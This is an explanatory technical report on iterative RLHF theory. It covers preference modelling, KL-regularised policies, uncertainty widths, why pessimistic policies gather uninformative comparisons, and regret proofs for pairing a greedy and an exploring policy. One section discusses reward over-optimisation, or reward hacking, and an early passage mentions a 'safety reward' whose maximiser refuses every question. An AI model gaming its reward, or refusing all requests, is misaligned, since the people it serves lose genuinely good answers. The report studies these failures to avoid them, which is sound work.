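# Pessimistic policies and uninformative comparisons in iterative RLHF

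## Preference labels, the penalty for departing from the reference, and repeated rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model (a network that scores answers) to them, then optimise the language model against those scores.

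Developers often repeat the last two steps. The updated model writes new answers, people compare them, and developers use the new comparisons to update the model again. Repetition, unlike a single pass, raises the question of which answers people should compare. A training method that discourages answers of uncertain quality protects the model against errors in the reward estimate. But people then compare answers much like the old ones in the next round, so the uncertainty may remain. Some researchers have proposed ways to make models explore more, and others have proved that no special exploration is necessary under some conditions.

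This literature treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The *reference policy* is the model at the start of preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, most of the theory relies on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, and the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on the difference:

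$$P(a^1 \text{ beats } a^2) = \sigma\big(r(x,a^1) - r(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal reward each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive these probabilities by modelling a labeller who sees each answer's reward plus fresh random noise and picks the answer with the larger sum. A single label therefore carries little information. Theorists often let rewards run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the worst answer still beats the best about 27% of the time.

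The usual way to estimate the rewards is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. If answer A beat answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap in reward is $\ln(73/27)$, about 0.99. In a small sample, A may win every comparison, say three out of three. The likelihood then keeps rising as the gap grows, so the estimate has no finite value unless something caps it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) caps it by bounding the size of the reward model's parameters.

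Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same votes as rewards of 5 and 4. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The uncertainty that matters in RLHF is therefore about the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt.

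The model also restricts which preferences are possible. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. No reward function can fit labellers who tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of the theory therefore also covers a "general preference" model, which replaces rewards with a win probability for each pair.

### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

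Simply maximising the estimated reward works badly. The reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those in its training data, and a policy that chases its highest scores soon leaves them behind. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a "safety reward", whose maximiser tends to refuse every question. The standard objective therefore charges a price for departing from the reference policy:

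$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[r(x,a)] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference policy seldom writes.

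The *KL weight* $\tau$ is written as $\eta$ in Xiong et al., $\beta$ in Rafailov et al., and $1/\eta$ in several of the regret proofs, so a large $\eta$ means a strong penalty in some papers and a weak one in others. This report always uses $\tau$, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(a|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,\exp(r(x,a)/\tau)}{Z(x)},$$

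where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Take a prompt with three possible answers. The reference policy writes A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. With $\tau = 1$ the best policy barely moves, and C rises from 1% to 1.6%. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value that Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, C rises to 56%. That policy lifts the average reward from 0.51 to 0.79 and pays a penalty of 0.19, for a net value of about 0.60. At $\tau = 1$ the same policy would score about −1.16, far worse than leaving the reference policy alone.

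Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this solution to express an answer's reward in terms of the policy, as $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$ that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the labels, with no separate reward model.

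### One labelling round

A *labelling round* is one cycle of collecting preferences and refitting. In the version that Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, lay out, it runs as follows:

1. Fit the reward estimate to every label collected so far.
2. Fit the policy to that estimate, with the KL penalty.
3. Draw fresh prompts, have the new policy write a pair of answers to each, ask labellers which answer in each pair is better, and add the results to the dataset for the next round.

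Large projects collect many comparisons in each round. Xiong and colleagues describe developers collecting new comparisons every week, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 project, which started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million during training. In proofs, a round is often just one prompt and one pair of responses. Academic researchers rarely pay people to label comparisons and instead use a *stand-in labeller*, a strong reward model or language model whose preferences are treated as the truth. Xiong and colleagues use UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

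The choice of policy from which the KL penalty is measured changes the objective, though this is easy to miss. Xiong and colleagues measure the penalty from the original reference policy in every round, while other researchers measure it from the previous round's policy. In the second case, each round multiplies in another factor of $\exp(r/\tau)$, so the penalty restrains the policy less as the rounds accumulate. After five rounds with an unchanged reward estimate, the policy is the one that a single step with a KL weight of $\tau/5$ would have produced.

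The source of the labelled pairs matters as much as their number. In *offline* training, all the labels are collected before training starts. Xiong and colleagues also count a method as offline if the policy generates new answers during training but a fixed reward model scores them, because no new labels are collected. In *online* training, labellers judge answers that the current policy has just generated. Exploration is *passive* if those answers vary only because sampling is random. *Active* exploration changes which answers are compared. It may add an *exploration bonus*, a term in the reward or the training loss that favours uncertain answers, or generate one answer of each pair with a separate policy built for exploration.

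In the three-answer example, the reference policy writes C once in a hundred answers, so about 2% of its pairs contain C, and passive exploration would eventually find it. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, and a good one may be so improbable that passive exploration would not find it within any realistic labelling budget.

### Uncertainty width

The *uncertainty width* of a reward difference is how far the true difference could plausibly lie from its estimate, given the labels so far. It has an exact form when rewards are linear, meaning that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

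Let $\psi$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in a pair. The labelled pairs enter through the matrix

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} \psi\,\psi^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. For a new pair with feature difference $\psi_{\text{new}}$,

$$\text{width} = c\,\sqrt{\psi_{\text{new}}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\psi_{\text{new}}}.$$

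Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for a suitable multiplier $c$, the true reward difference lies within this width of the estimate for all pairs and rounds at once with high probability.

Suppose answers have two features, politeness and use of a worked example, and 99 past pairs each differed only by one unit of politeness. With $\lambda = 1$, the matrix has diagonal entries of 100 for politeness and 1 for the worked example. A new pair that differs only by one unit of politeness has a width of $c/\sqrt{100} = 0.1c$. A pair that differs only in the worked example has a width of $c$, ten times as large, because no past pair differed in that feature. One more politeness label would cut the first width from $0.1c$ to $0.0995c$, while one worked-example label would cut the second from $c$ to $0.71c$.

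Because $\Sigma$ does not include the labellers' verdicts, how much a comparison narrows the width in the linear case (leaving $c$ aside) depends on which pair people judge, not on which answer wins. We can therefore calculate how much a label would narrow the width before collecting it.

The multiplier $c$ grows with the number of features and, more steeply, with the size of the reward gaps the model allows. It grows with the gaps because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens when they are large. A response whose reward is higher by 4 wins 98.2% of comparisons and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3%, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell the two gaps apart.

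Linearity is a strong assumption about language. For a broader class of reward functions, the theory measures uncertainty by how much two candidate functions can differ on the new pair relative to their total difference on the old ones. Xiong and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates have no closed form for neural networks, so practitioners use heuristics. They commonly train several reward models (five, in one method the paper describes) and treat the spread of their scores as the uncertainty.

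*Coverage* uses the same measurement to compare the best policy with the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues subtract the average features of the reference policy's answers from those of the best policy's answers, then measure the uncertainty in the direction of that difference. If the two policies differ mainly in politeness, the 99 labels above cover the best policy well. If they differ mainly in the use of worked examples, the labels hardly cover it, and another thousand labels on politeness would not help.

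### Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic policies, and regret

A *pessimistic policy* maximises the KL-regularised objective using the reward estimate minus the width. A *greedy policy* uses the estimate alone, and an *optimistic policy* uses the estimate plus the width or a substitute for the width. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the width of a single answer means its width relative to a baseline, usually the reference policy's typical answer.

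*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses "greedy sampling" to mean drawing answers from the KL-regularised solution with the estimated reward plugged in. This policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy can produce. In most bandit problems, which involve repeated choices under uncertainty, a greedy learner instead always takes the option with the highest estimated reward.

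In the same three-answer example, with $\tau = 0.1$, the rewards are now estimated from labels. The estimates are $0.5 \pm 0.05$ for A and $0.6 \pm 0.1$ for B. C has hardly appeared in any comparison, and its estimate is $0.6 \pm 0.4$. Suppose the estimates for A and B are exactly right and C's true reward is at one end of its range or the other. The last two columns of the table give the shortfall, which is how far a policy's objective value $J$ falls below the best policy's. For this objective, the shortfall equals $\tau$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the best one.

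| Policy | Reward used for C | Share of answers that are C | Shortfall if C is really 1.0 | Shortfall if C is really 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.08% | 0.084 | 0.002 |
| Greedy | 0.6 | 2.3% | 0.072 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 1.0 | 41% | 0.006 | 0.250 |

In a single round, pessimism is the cautious choice because its worst-case loss is a third of optimism's. A formal result for fixed datasets also favors pessimism. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy based on the plain maximum-likelihood estimate can fail where a pessimistic one comes close to the best achievable rate, given adequate coverage.

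Repeated rounds call for a different measure. *Regret* is the total shortfall over all rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward and $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$. Suppose C really is worth 1.0. A pessimistic policy whose estimate and width for C never changed would lose 0.084 in every round, or 0.84 over ten. If C is really worth 0.2, an optimistic policy loses 0.25 at once, but two answers in five are now C, and labels on them soon bring the estimate down. What counts over many rounds is how fast the shortfall shrinks. A regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ reaches about 100 after 10,000 rounds, constants aside, and one that grows like $\log T$ reaches about 9.

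Papers define regret differently. When two different policies write the two answers in a pair, proofs usually count regret only for the first, the *main agent*, so the second, the *enhancer*, can write answers chosen to make the comparison informative. Zhang and colleagues bound "preference regret", which replaces the gap in $J$ with a gap in win rates against the policy that supplies the other answer. If that policy's answer has reward 0.6, an answer with reward 1.0 beats it 60% of the time and another answer with reward 0.6 beats it 50% of the time, so giving the lower-reward answer instead of the higher one adds 0.10 to the regret that round. Preference regret leaves out the KL penalty, so a bound on one kind of regret does not carry over directly to the other.

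## Why a pessimistic policy collects comparisons that leave the reward uncertain

Pessimism is a defence against *reward over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This happens because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those that people compared. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reproduced the effect with a policy of 410 million parameters, a reward model of 70 million and a stand-in labeller of 7 billion. In the first labelling round, the average score from the stand-in labeller collapsed and fell below zero after the policy's KL divergence from the reference passed about 200.

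*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF and DPO share this weakness. Both treat the estimated rewards as exact, so they favour an answer whose estimate is slightly higher even when that estimate is much less certain.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic learner gives up options that might be excellent. This is reasonable offline, because a learner with a fixed dataset cannot find out whether an uncertain answer is good.

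### The guarantee on fixed data

Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy is no worse than the reference policy, however poorly the labels cover the possible answers. The proof is short. For any policy $\pi$, define

$$L(\pi) = \text{estimated reward lead over } \pi_{\text{ref}} \;-\; \text{width of that lead} \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The width here is computed for the policy as a whole and, like coverage, depends on how the policy's average features differ from the reference policy's. The reference policy's lead over itself, width and KL penalty are all zero, so $L(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0$. The pessimistic policy maximises $L$, so its $L$ is at least 0. With high probability, the true lead is at least the estimated lead minus the width, so the pessimistic policy's true objective $J$ is at least the reference policy's plus $L$, and therefore no lower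 than the reference policy's.

The same reasoning shows that the pessimistic policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice that other policy's width. It is therefore close to the best policy when the labels cover the best policy well. Otherwise, the guarantee may be only that it is no worse than the reference policy, which a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would also satisfy.

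All of this assumes linear rewards and holds only when the penalty applies to the policy's average. Most implementations instead subtract a width from each answer's reward, because developers can then pass the lowered rewards to a standard training algorithm. Xiong and colleagues bound the shortfall of this version too, but the bound isn't zero for the reference policy, because its individual answers differ from their average and so each has some width. In one case in the worked example below, the answer-by-answer version ends up worse than the reference policy.

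*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines the pessimistic policy as the one with the highest worst-case reward over all reward parameters consistent with the labels. For linear rewards, this is the same as subtracting a confidence width from the estimated reward. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that the convergence proof for answer-by-answer pessimism requires bounded rewards, which a neural reward model may not produce.

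### Ensembles and pessimistic fine-tuning

For neural networks, which have no exact width, the five-model ensemble that Xiong and colleagues describe turns the disagreement among its members into a penalty:

$$\hat r(x,a) = \text{mean of the scores} - k \cdot \text{variance of the scores},$$

where developers tune $k$ by hand. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for $k$. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, but who pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the price equals the KL weight $\tau$, the worst-case reward is

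$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

which for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$. So $k$ should be $1/2\tau$. A very large $\tau$ gives the plain mean, and a $\tau$ near zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble, which is another rule that developers use.

Suppose five reward models score an answer 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.7. With $\tau = 0.1$, the exact worst-case formula gives 0.26, while the variance rule gives 0.075, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure and calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%. They still recommend the variance rule as a default because small ensembles estimate the finer corrections even less reliably. They also set the adversary's penalty coefficient equal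 to $\tau$, which they acknowledge is for simplicity; the argument doesn't require it.

Pessimism can also go into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. Draw 64 answers to a prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
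2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy, while still predicting the human labels accurately.

The reward model can therefore keep a score high only where the labels support it. Xu and colleagues prove that choosing the best of $n$ answers by this reward does about as well as choosing by any other reward in the class, if the data cover the resulting policy and the class contains the true reward. On Reddit summarisation with 64 candidates per post, PET raised the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

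Direct training on labels can also include pessimism. DPO computes an answer's reward from how far the policy has raised its probability above the reference. Xiong and colleagues add the winner's width minus the loser's width to the reward gap inside the DPO loss. If the labels imply a gap of 1.0 and the winner's width exceeds the loser's by 0.5, the policy needs to account for only the remaining 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, it raises the winner's odds against the loser by a factor of about 150, compared with about 22,000 under ordinary DPO.

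Xu and colleagues study only offline data. Xiong and colleagues also use pessimism only in their offline algorithm. When new labels arrive in rounds, their main agent is greedy.

### What one comparison adds

The previous section measured uncertainty with the matrix $\Sigma$, which counts every past pair equally however lopsided the preference. A more exact account starts from the probability of a label. Let $\psi$ be the feature difference between the two answers and $g$ their true gap in reward. The label's log-likelihood is $\log\sigma(g)$ if the first answer wins and $\log\sigma(-g)$ if it loses. The curvature of both functions is $-\sigma'(g)$, so whichever answer wins, the label adds

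$$\sigma'(g)\,\psi\psi^{\top}, \qquad \sigma'(g) = \sigma(g)\big(1-\sigma(g)\big),$$

to the information about the reward weights. Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. The estimate's variance is roughly the inverse of the total.

The slope $\sigma'(g)$ is largest when the two answers are equally good:

| Reward gap | How often the better answer wins | Slope $\sigma'$ | Labels needed to match one label at gap 0 |
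|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

A pessimistic policy's comparisons leave the reward uncertain because its answers are too similar, not because people's preferences between them are nearly even. Suppose people compare explanations that use a worked example with explanations that don't, and the votes split 50 to 50 over 100 comparisons. Those labels show that the two styles differ in reward by no more than about 0.4, which is useful if nobody had compared them before. A hundred comparisons between two nearly identical explanations would also split evenly, but they would leave the value of worked examples as uncertain as it was.

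The information in a comparison scales with the square of $\psi$, the difference between the two responses. A pair that differs a tenth as much as another carries about a hundredth of the information, so it takes about a hundred such labels to match one label on the other pair.

A larger feature difference $\psi$ can lower the slope $\sigma'(g)$, because answers that differ more may also differ more in reward. If a single feature separates two answers and its weight is fixed, the information $\sigma'(g)\,\psi^2$ peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. Beyond that gap, the preference is so lopsided that a larger feature difference yields less information. On the 0-to-1 reward scale, the gap is at most 1, so the slope stays between 0.197 and 0.25 and the information depends almost entirely on the feature difference.

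The flattening also explains why the width multiplier $c$ grows so quickly when the theory allows large rewards. Proofs often have to assume the flattest slope the model permits. In Xiong et al. this slope is $\gamma = \sigma'(B)$, where $B$ bounds the size of the reward weights, and $c$ grows like $1/\gamma$, which is about 5 for $B = 1$ and 150 for $B = 5$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is named after this exponential growth with the largest reward.

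### Two reasons a policy stays close to the reference

Both the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty can keep a policy near the reference, and they do so for different reasons.

The KL penalty applies to any change in probability from the reference policy, whether or not people have compared the answers concerned. It doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. It is part of the objective and also applies to the best policy under the true reward, so staying close to the reference policy because of it adds nothing to regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps a greedy policy's probability for any answer within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of the reference policy's. The later proofs about greedy sampling use this bound.

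The uncertainty penalty charges for moving towards answers that people haven't compared. That amounts to staying near the reference if the reference policy wrote the labelled pairs. Take $n$ pairs, each consisting of two independent answers from the reference policy. The feature difference between two independent answers has twice the covariance of a single answer, so once $n$ is large, $\Sigma \approx 2n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}$. The width of an answer with features $\phi$, relative to the average reference answer $\bar\phi$, is then about

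$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2n}}\,\sqrt{(\phi-\bar\phi)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\,(\phi-\bar\phi)}.$$

This measures distance from the reference policy's typical answer, giving more weight to directions in which the reference seldom varies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of this form, measured from the average features of the supervised fine-tuned model's answers. More pairs of the same kind shrink the width only with the square root of their number, and they shrink it least in the directions where the reference policy rarely varies.

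Xu and colleagues separated the two penalties in an experiment. They trained policies on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty, and measured each policy's win rate against human-written summaries and its KL divergence from the reference:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
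| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward moved about ten times as far from the reference and still wrote good summaries. So in this case the KL penalty was needed to keep the policy close. The evidence is modest because the best two win rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, the models are small (1 billion parameters), and one language model did the judging.

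A divergence of 114 also does not show that the policy wrote the kinds of answers about which the reward model was most uncertain. KL divergence adds up over the words of an answer, so a consistent change of style can produce a large total without changing any feature whose reward the labels left uncertain. The next round of comparisons will be more informative if the new answers differ from each other in ways that people have rarely compared.

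*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) examines SAC and TD3, two popular algorithms for robot control and similar tasks that choose actions by maximising a lower bound on their estimated value. The policy concentrates around the lower bound's peak and tries little else, which the paper calls "pessimistic underexploration". If the lower bound is too low for some action, the learner is less likely to try that action and get the data that would correct the estimate, whereas an upper bound that is too high is corrected when the learner tries the overrated action and sees the result. In RLHF, a label gives less information than a measured reward, and only about the two answers in the pair.

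### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy writes equally often, and $\tau = 0.1$. A is the baseline, with reward 0 and no uncertainty. The estimated reward is 0.3 for B, with a width of 0.1, and 0.2 for C, with a width of 0.8. Earlier labels compared A with B many times and rarely involved C.

The pessimistic policy uses rewards of 0, 0.2 and −0.6. Dividing by $\tau$ and exponentiating gives weights of 1, 7.4 and 0.0025, so C's share of the answers is 0.03%. A pair helps estimate C's reward only if it compares C with another answer. If both answers come from the same policy and C's share is $p$, the probability of such a pair is $2p(1-p)$, which is about 0.6 in 1,000 for the pessimistic policy.

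The greedy policy uses rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.2 and writes C 26% of the time, which gives 384 useful pairs in 1,000. The optimistic policy uses 0, 0.4 and 1.0 and writes C 99.7% of the time. If it writes both answers, nearly every pair compares C with C, and only 5 pairs in 1,000 are useful.

If a width is two standard errors, C's width of 0.8 corresponds to a standard error of 0.4, or $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ units of information. Each useful label adds about 0.25 units, since the estimated reward gaps are small. The 384 labels from the greedy policy therefore add 96, for a total of about 102. This reduces the standard error to about 0.1 and the width to about 0.2.

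| Who writes the two answers | Pairs in 1,000 that set C against another answer | C's width afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic and pessimistic | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Greedy and greedy | 384 | 0.20 |
| Optimistic and optimistic | 5 | 0.73 |
| Optimistic and greedy | 739 | 0.14 |

The last column treats the other answer's reward as known. Most of the useful pairs compare C with B, and accounting for B's own uncertainty raises two of the figures, from 0.20 to 0.22 and from 0.14 to 0.17. The other two hardly change.

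Comparing two optimistic answers is almost as uninformative as comparing two pessimistic ones, because C is now on both sides of nearly every pair instead of rarely appearing. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves lower bounds showing that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they choose pairs.

Here the reference policy writes C a third of the time, so the KL penalty pulls C's share up towards a third. With $\tau = 1$, the pessimistic policy would produce 318 useful pairs in 1,000 and the greedy policy 450. The KL penalty works against C if the reference policy seldom writes it. Suppose the reference policy writes C 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With $\tau = 0.1$, the greedy policy's useful pairs fall from 384 in 1,000 to 14, and the pessimistic policy produces one useful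 pair in about 84,000. The effects of the two penalties multiply, because the reference policy gives C a low starting probability and a width of 0.8 divides C's odds against A by a further $e^{0.8/0.1}$, about 3,000.

A smaller $\tau$ makes the uncertainty penalty stronger in this sense, because the penalty's effect depends on the width divided by $\tau$. The effect is stronger still under the variance rule that Hahami and colleagues derive, since the penalty itself also grows as $\tau$ falls. Relaxing the KL penalty lets a pessimistic policy favour B over A more strongly and makes it less likely to write C.

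The pessimistic policy may also end up worse than the reference policy it started from. If C's true reward is 1.0, the top of its range, the objective $J$ is 0.43 for the reference policy and 0.19 for the pessimistic one. The guarantee from Xiong and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the example subtracts a width from each answer separately. A penalty on the policy's average, measured from the reference policy's average, would have avoided this.

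These calculations hold each policy fixed while it generates all 1,000 pairs. In practice developers refit the policy between rounds, so a few labels on C could raise C's share and bring in more labels. This feedback starts slowly for the pessimistic policy. If developers refitted it after every label, and the estimates and B's width didn't change, C's width would take about 20,000 pairs to fall to 0.2. Nearly half of those pairs would be needed for the first step, from 0.8 to 0.67. B's width would actually shrink too, which would raise B's lower bound and make C even rarer. If C is really worth 1.0, the few labels it gets would tend to raise its estimate and speed up the process.

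The three-answer example is also a hard case for pessimism because its answers share no features. Real answers share features, so a label on one reduces the uncertainty about others. If C differs from the other answers mainly by including a worked example, and the policy already uses worked examples for other prompts, comparisons on those prompts will reduce the uncertainty about C's reward even if no one ever judges C. The problem is worst when an uncertain feature appears only in answers that the policy avoids on every prompt.

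In one set-up, Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model in each of four rounds, and a pessimistic policy maximised the lowest score that any of the models so far gave to an answer. In another, they pooled all the labels and trained a single reward model, with no pessimism. Pooling did better with reward models of 70 million parameters, but with 160 million the lowest-score rule came close to it by the fourth round. These results are weak evidence that pessimism is a disadvantage in repeated rounds, because the set-ups also differed in how many labels each reward model learned from. Wolf and colleagues compared final scores and did not measure how much uncertainty each policy's comparisons removed.

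## Proofs about pairing an exploiting policy with an exploring one

In the three-answer example, the most useful pairs compared a greedy policy's answer with one from a policy that favoured the uncertain answer. Xiong and colleagues build an algorithm around this pairing, with a greedy main agent and an exploring enhancer, and prove how many labels it needs. Developers keep the main agent and use the enhancer only to supply the other answer in each comparison.

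### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from a set of old labelled pairs, which may be empty, and runs for $T$ labelling rounds of $m$ pairs each. In every round, two policies each write one answer per pair:

1. The main agent $\pi_t$ is the greedy policy for the reward estimate fitted to all labels so far.
2. The enhancer is the reference policy if the old labels cover the best policy well. Otherwise, it is the policy that differs most from the main agent in directions the labels have left uncertain.

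After the last round, developers keep whichever of the $T$ main agents does best on a validation set.

The exploring version of the enhancer needs a width for whole policies. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of a policy's answers and let

$$W_t(\pi,\pi') = c\,\sqrt{(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))^{\top}\,\Sigma_t^{-1}\,(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))}.$$

The enhancer is the policy $\pi'$ with the largest $W_t(\pi',\pi_t)$ among those that satisfy

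$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_t) \;\le\; W_t(\pi',\pi_t).$$

The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main agent, and the right side is the uncertainty that labellers could resolve as a result. The main agent itself always satisfies the limit, because both sides are then zero.

In the version of the example where the reference policy writes C 1% of the time, $\tau = 0.1$ and C has a width of 0.8, the main agent writes C 0.7% of the time. This calculation ignores B's smaller width. A policy that always writes C has a width of 0.79 relative to the main agent and a KL penalty of $0.1 \times \ln(1/0.007)$, about 0.50. Because the penalty is smaller than the width, this policy satisfies the limit and becomes the enhancer. Out of 1,000 pairs, 993 then compare C with another answer, whereas only 14 would if the main agent wrote both answers.

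As labels accumulate and uncertainty shrinks, the limit tightens and the enhancer moves back towards the main agent. If the reference policy writes all three answers equally often, the main agent writes C 26% of the time. An enhancer that always writes C then satisfies the limit only while C's width is above about 0.18. If the reward estimates stay the same, the enhancer can write C at most 72% of the time once the width falls to 0.1, and at most 48% once it falls to 0.05.

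### Why the main agent approaches the best policy

The proof relies on the best policy $\pi^*$ always being a permitted enhancer, with high probability. Under the estimated reward, the main agent is optimal, and $\pi^*$ falls short of it by exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$. Under the true reward, $\pi^*$ is at least as good as the main agent. Replacing the estimated reward with the true one must therefore change the difference in value between the two policies by at least $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$. With high probability, this change is at most the width between the two policies, so $\pi^*$ satisfies the limit on enhancers.

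The same reasoning bounds the main agent's shortfall:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; W_t(\pi^*,\pi_t) \;\le\; W_t(\text{enhancer},\pi_t).$$

The last step holds because $\pi^*$ is a permitted policy and the enhancer has the largest width of any permitted policy. The argument works without knowing which policy is best. If the enhancer's width is small, the main agent must be nearly optimal.

It remains to show that the enhancer's width cannot stay large. Each round of comparisons adds information in the direction that separated the two policies, and $d$ features give only about $d$ separate directions to learn about. After roughly $d\log d$ rounds, there must have been a round in which the enhancer's width, leaving aside the multiplier $c$, was of order one. The multiplier shrinks as $\sqrt{d/(\gamma^2 m)}$, where $\gamma$ is the flattest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve that the model allows.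 Setting $m = d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ brings the shortfall down to the target error $\varepsilon$, and the total number of labels is about

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms. The theorem makes no assumption about what the old labels cover.

With 100 features, an error of 0.1 and reward weights bounded by 1, the formula gives about 26 million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising the bound to 5 gives about 23 billion. These are upper bounds, more useful for showing how the number of labels grows than for planning how many to collect. Halving the error or doubling the number of features quadruples the number of labels.

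The theorem is further from practice in the number of rounds it requires. For 100 features, $d\log d$ is several hundred rounds, which would take years at one round a week. Xiong and colleagues' experiments ran for three rounds. If there are far fewer rounds than features, the argument about running out of directions no longer gives a useful bound, however many pairs people label in each round.

### Why the enhancer may be a bad policy

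The guarantee covers only the main agent, and the bound above does not include the enhancer's average reward. The enhancer's answers go to labellers, and even poor ones can be useful, since a label showing that an uncertain answer is poor rules it out for the main agent too.

The one drawback of a very poor enhancer is that its answers may lose nearly every comparison, in which case the labels carry little information. The proof already accounts for this through the factor $1/\gamma^2$, which is only about 26 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

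The main agent's guarantee holds without the KL limit, since a search over all policies would also include $\pi^*$. The limit matters if people also use the enhancer's answers, such as in a live product that shows users two answers. It keeps the enhancer's shortfall relative to the main agent within twice the width between them. Xiong and colleagues use this to show that, with one pair per round, the average regret of the two policies grows like $d\sqrt{T}/\gamma$, as the main agent's regret does.

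### Where the proof uses linear rewards

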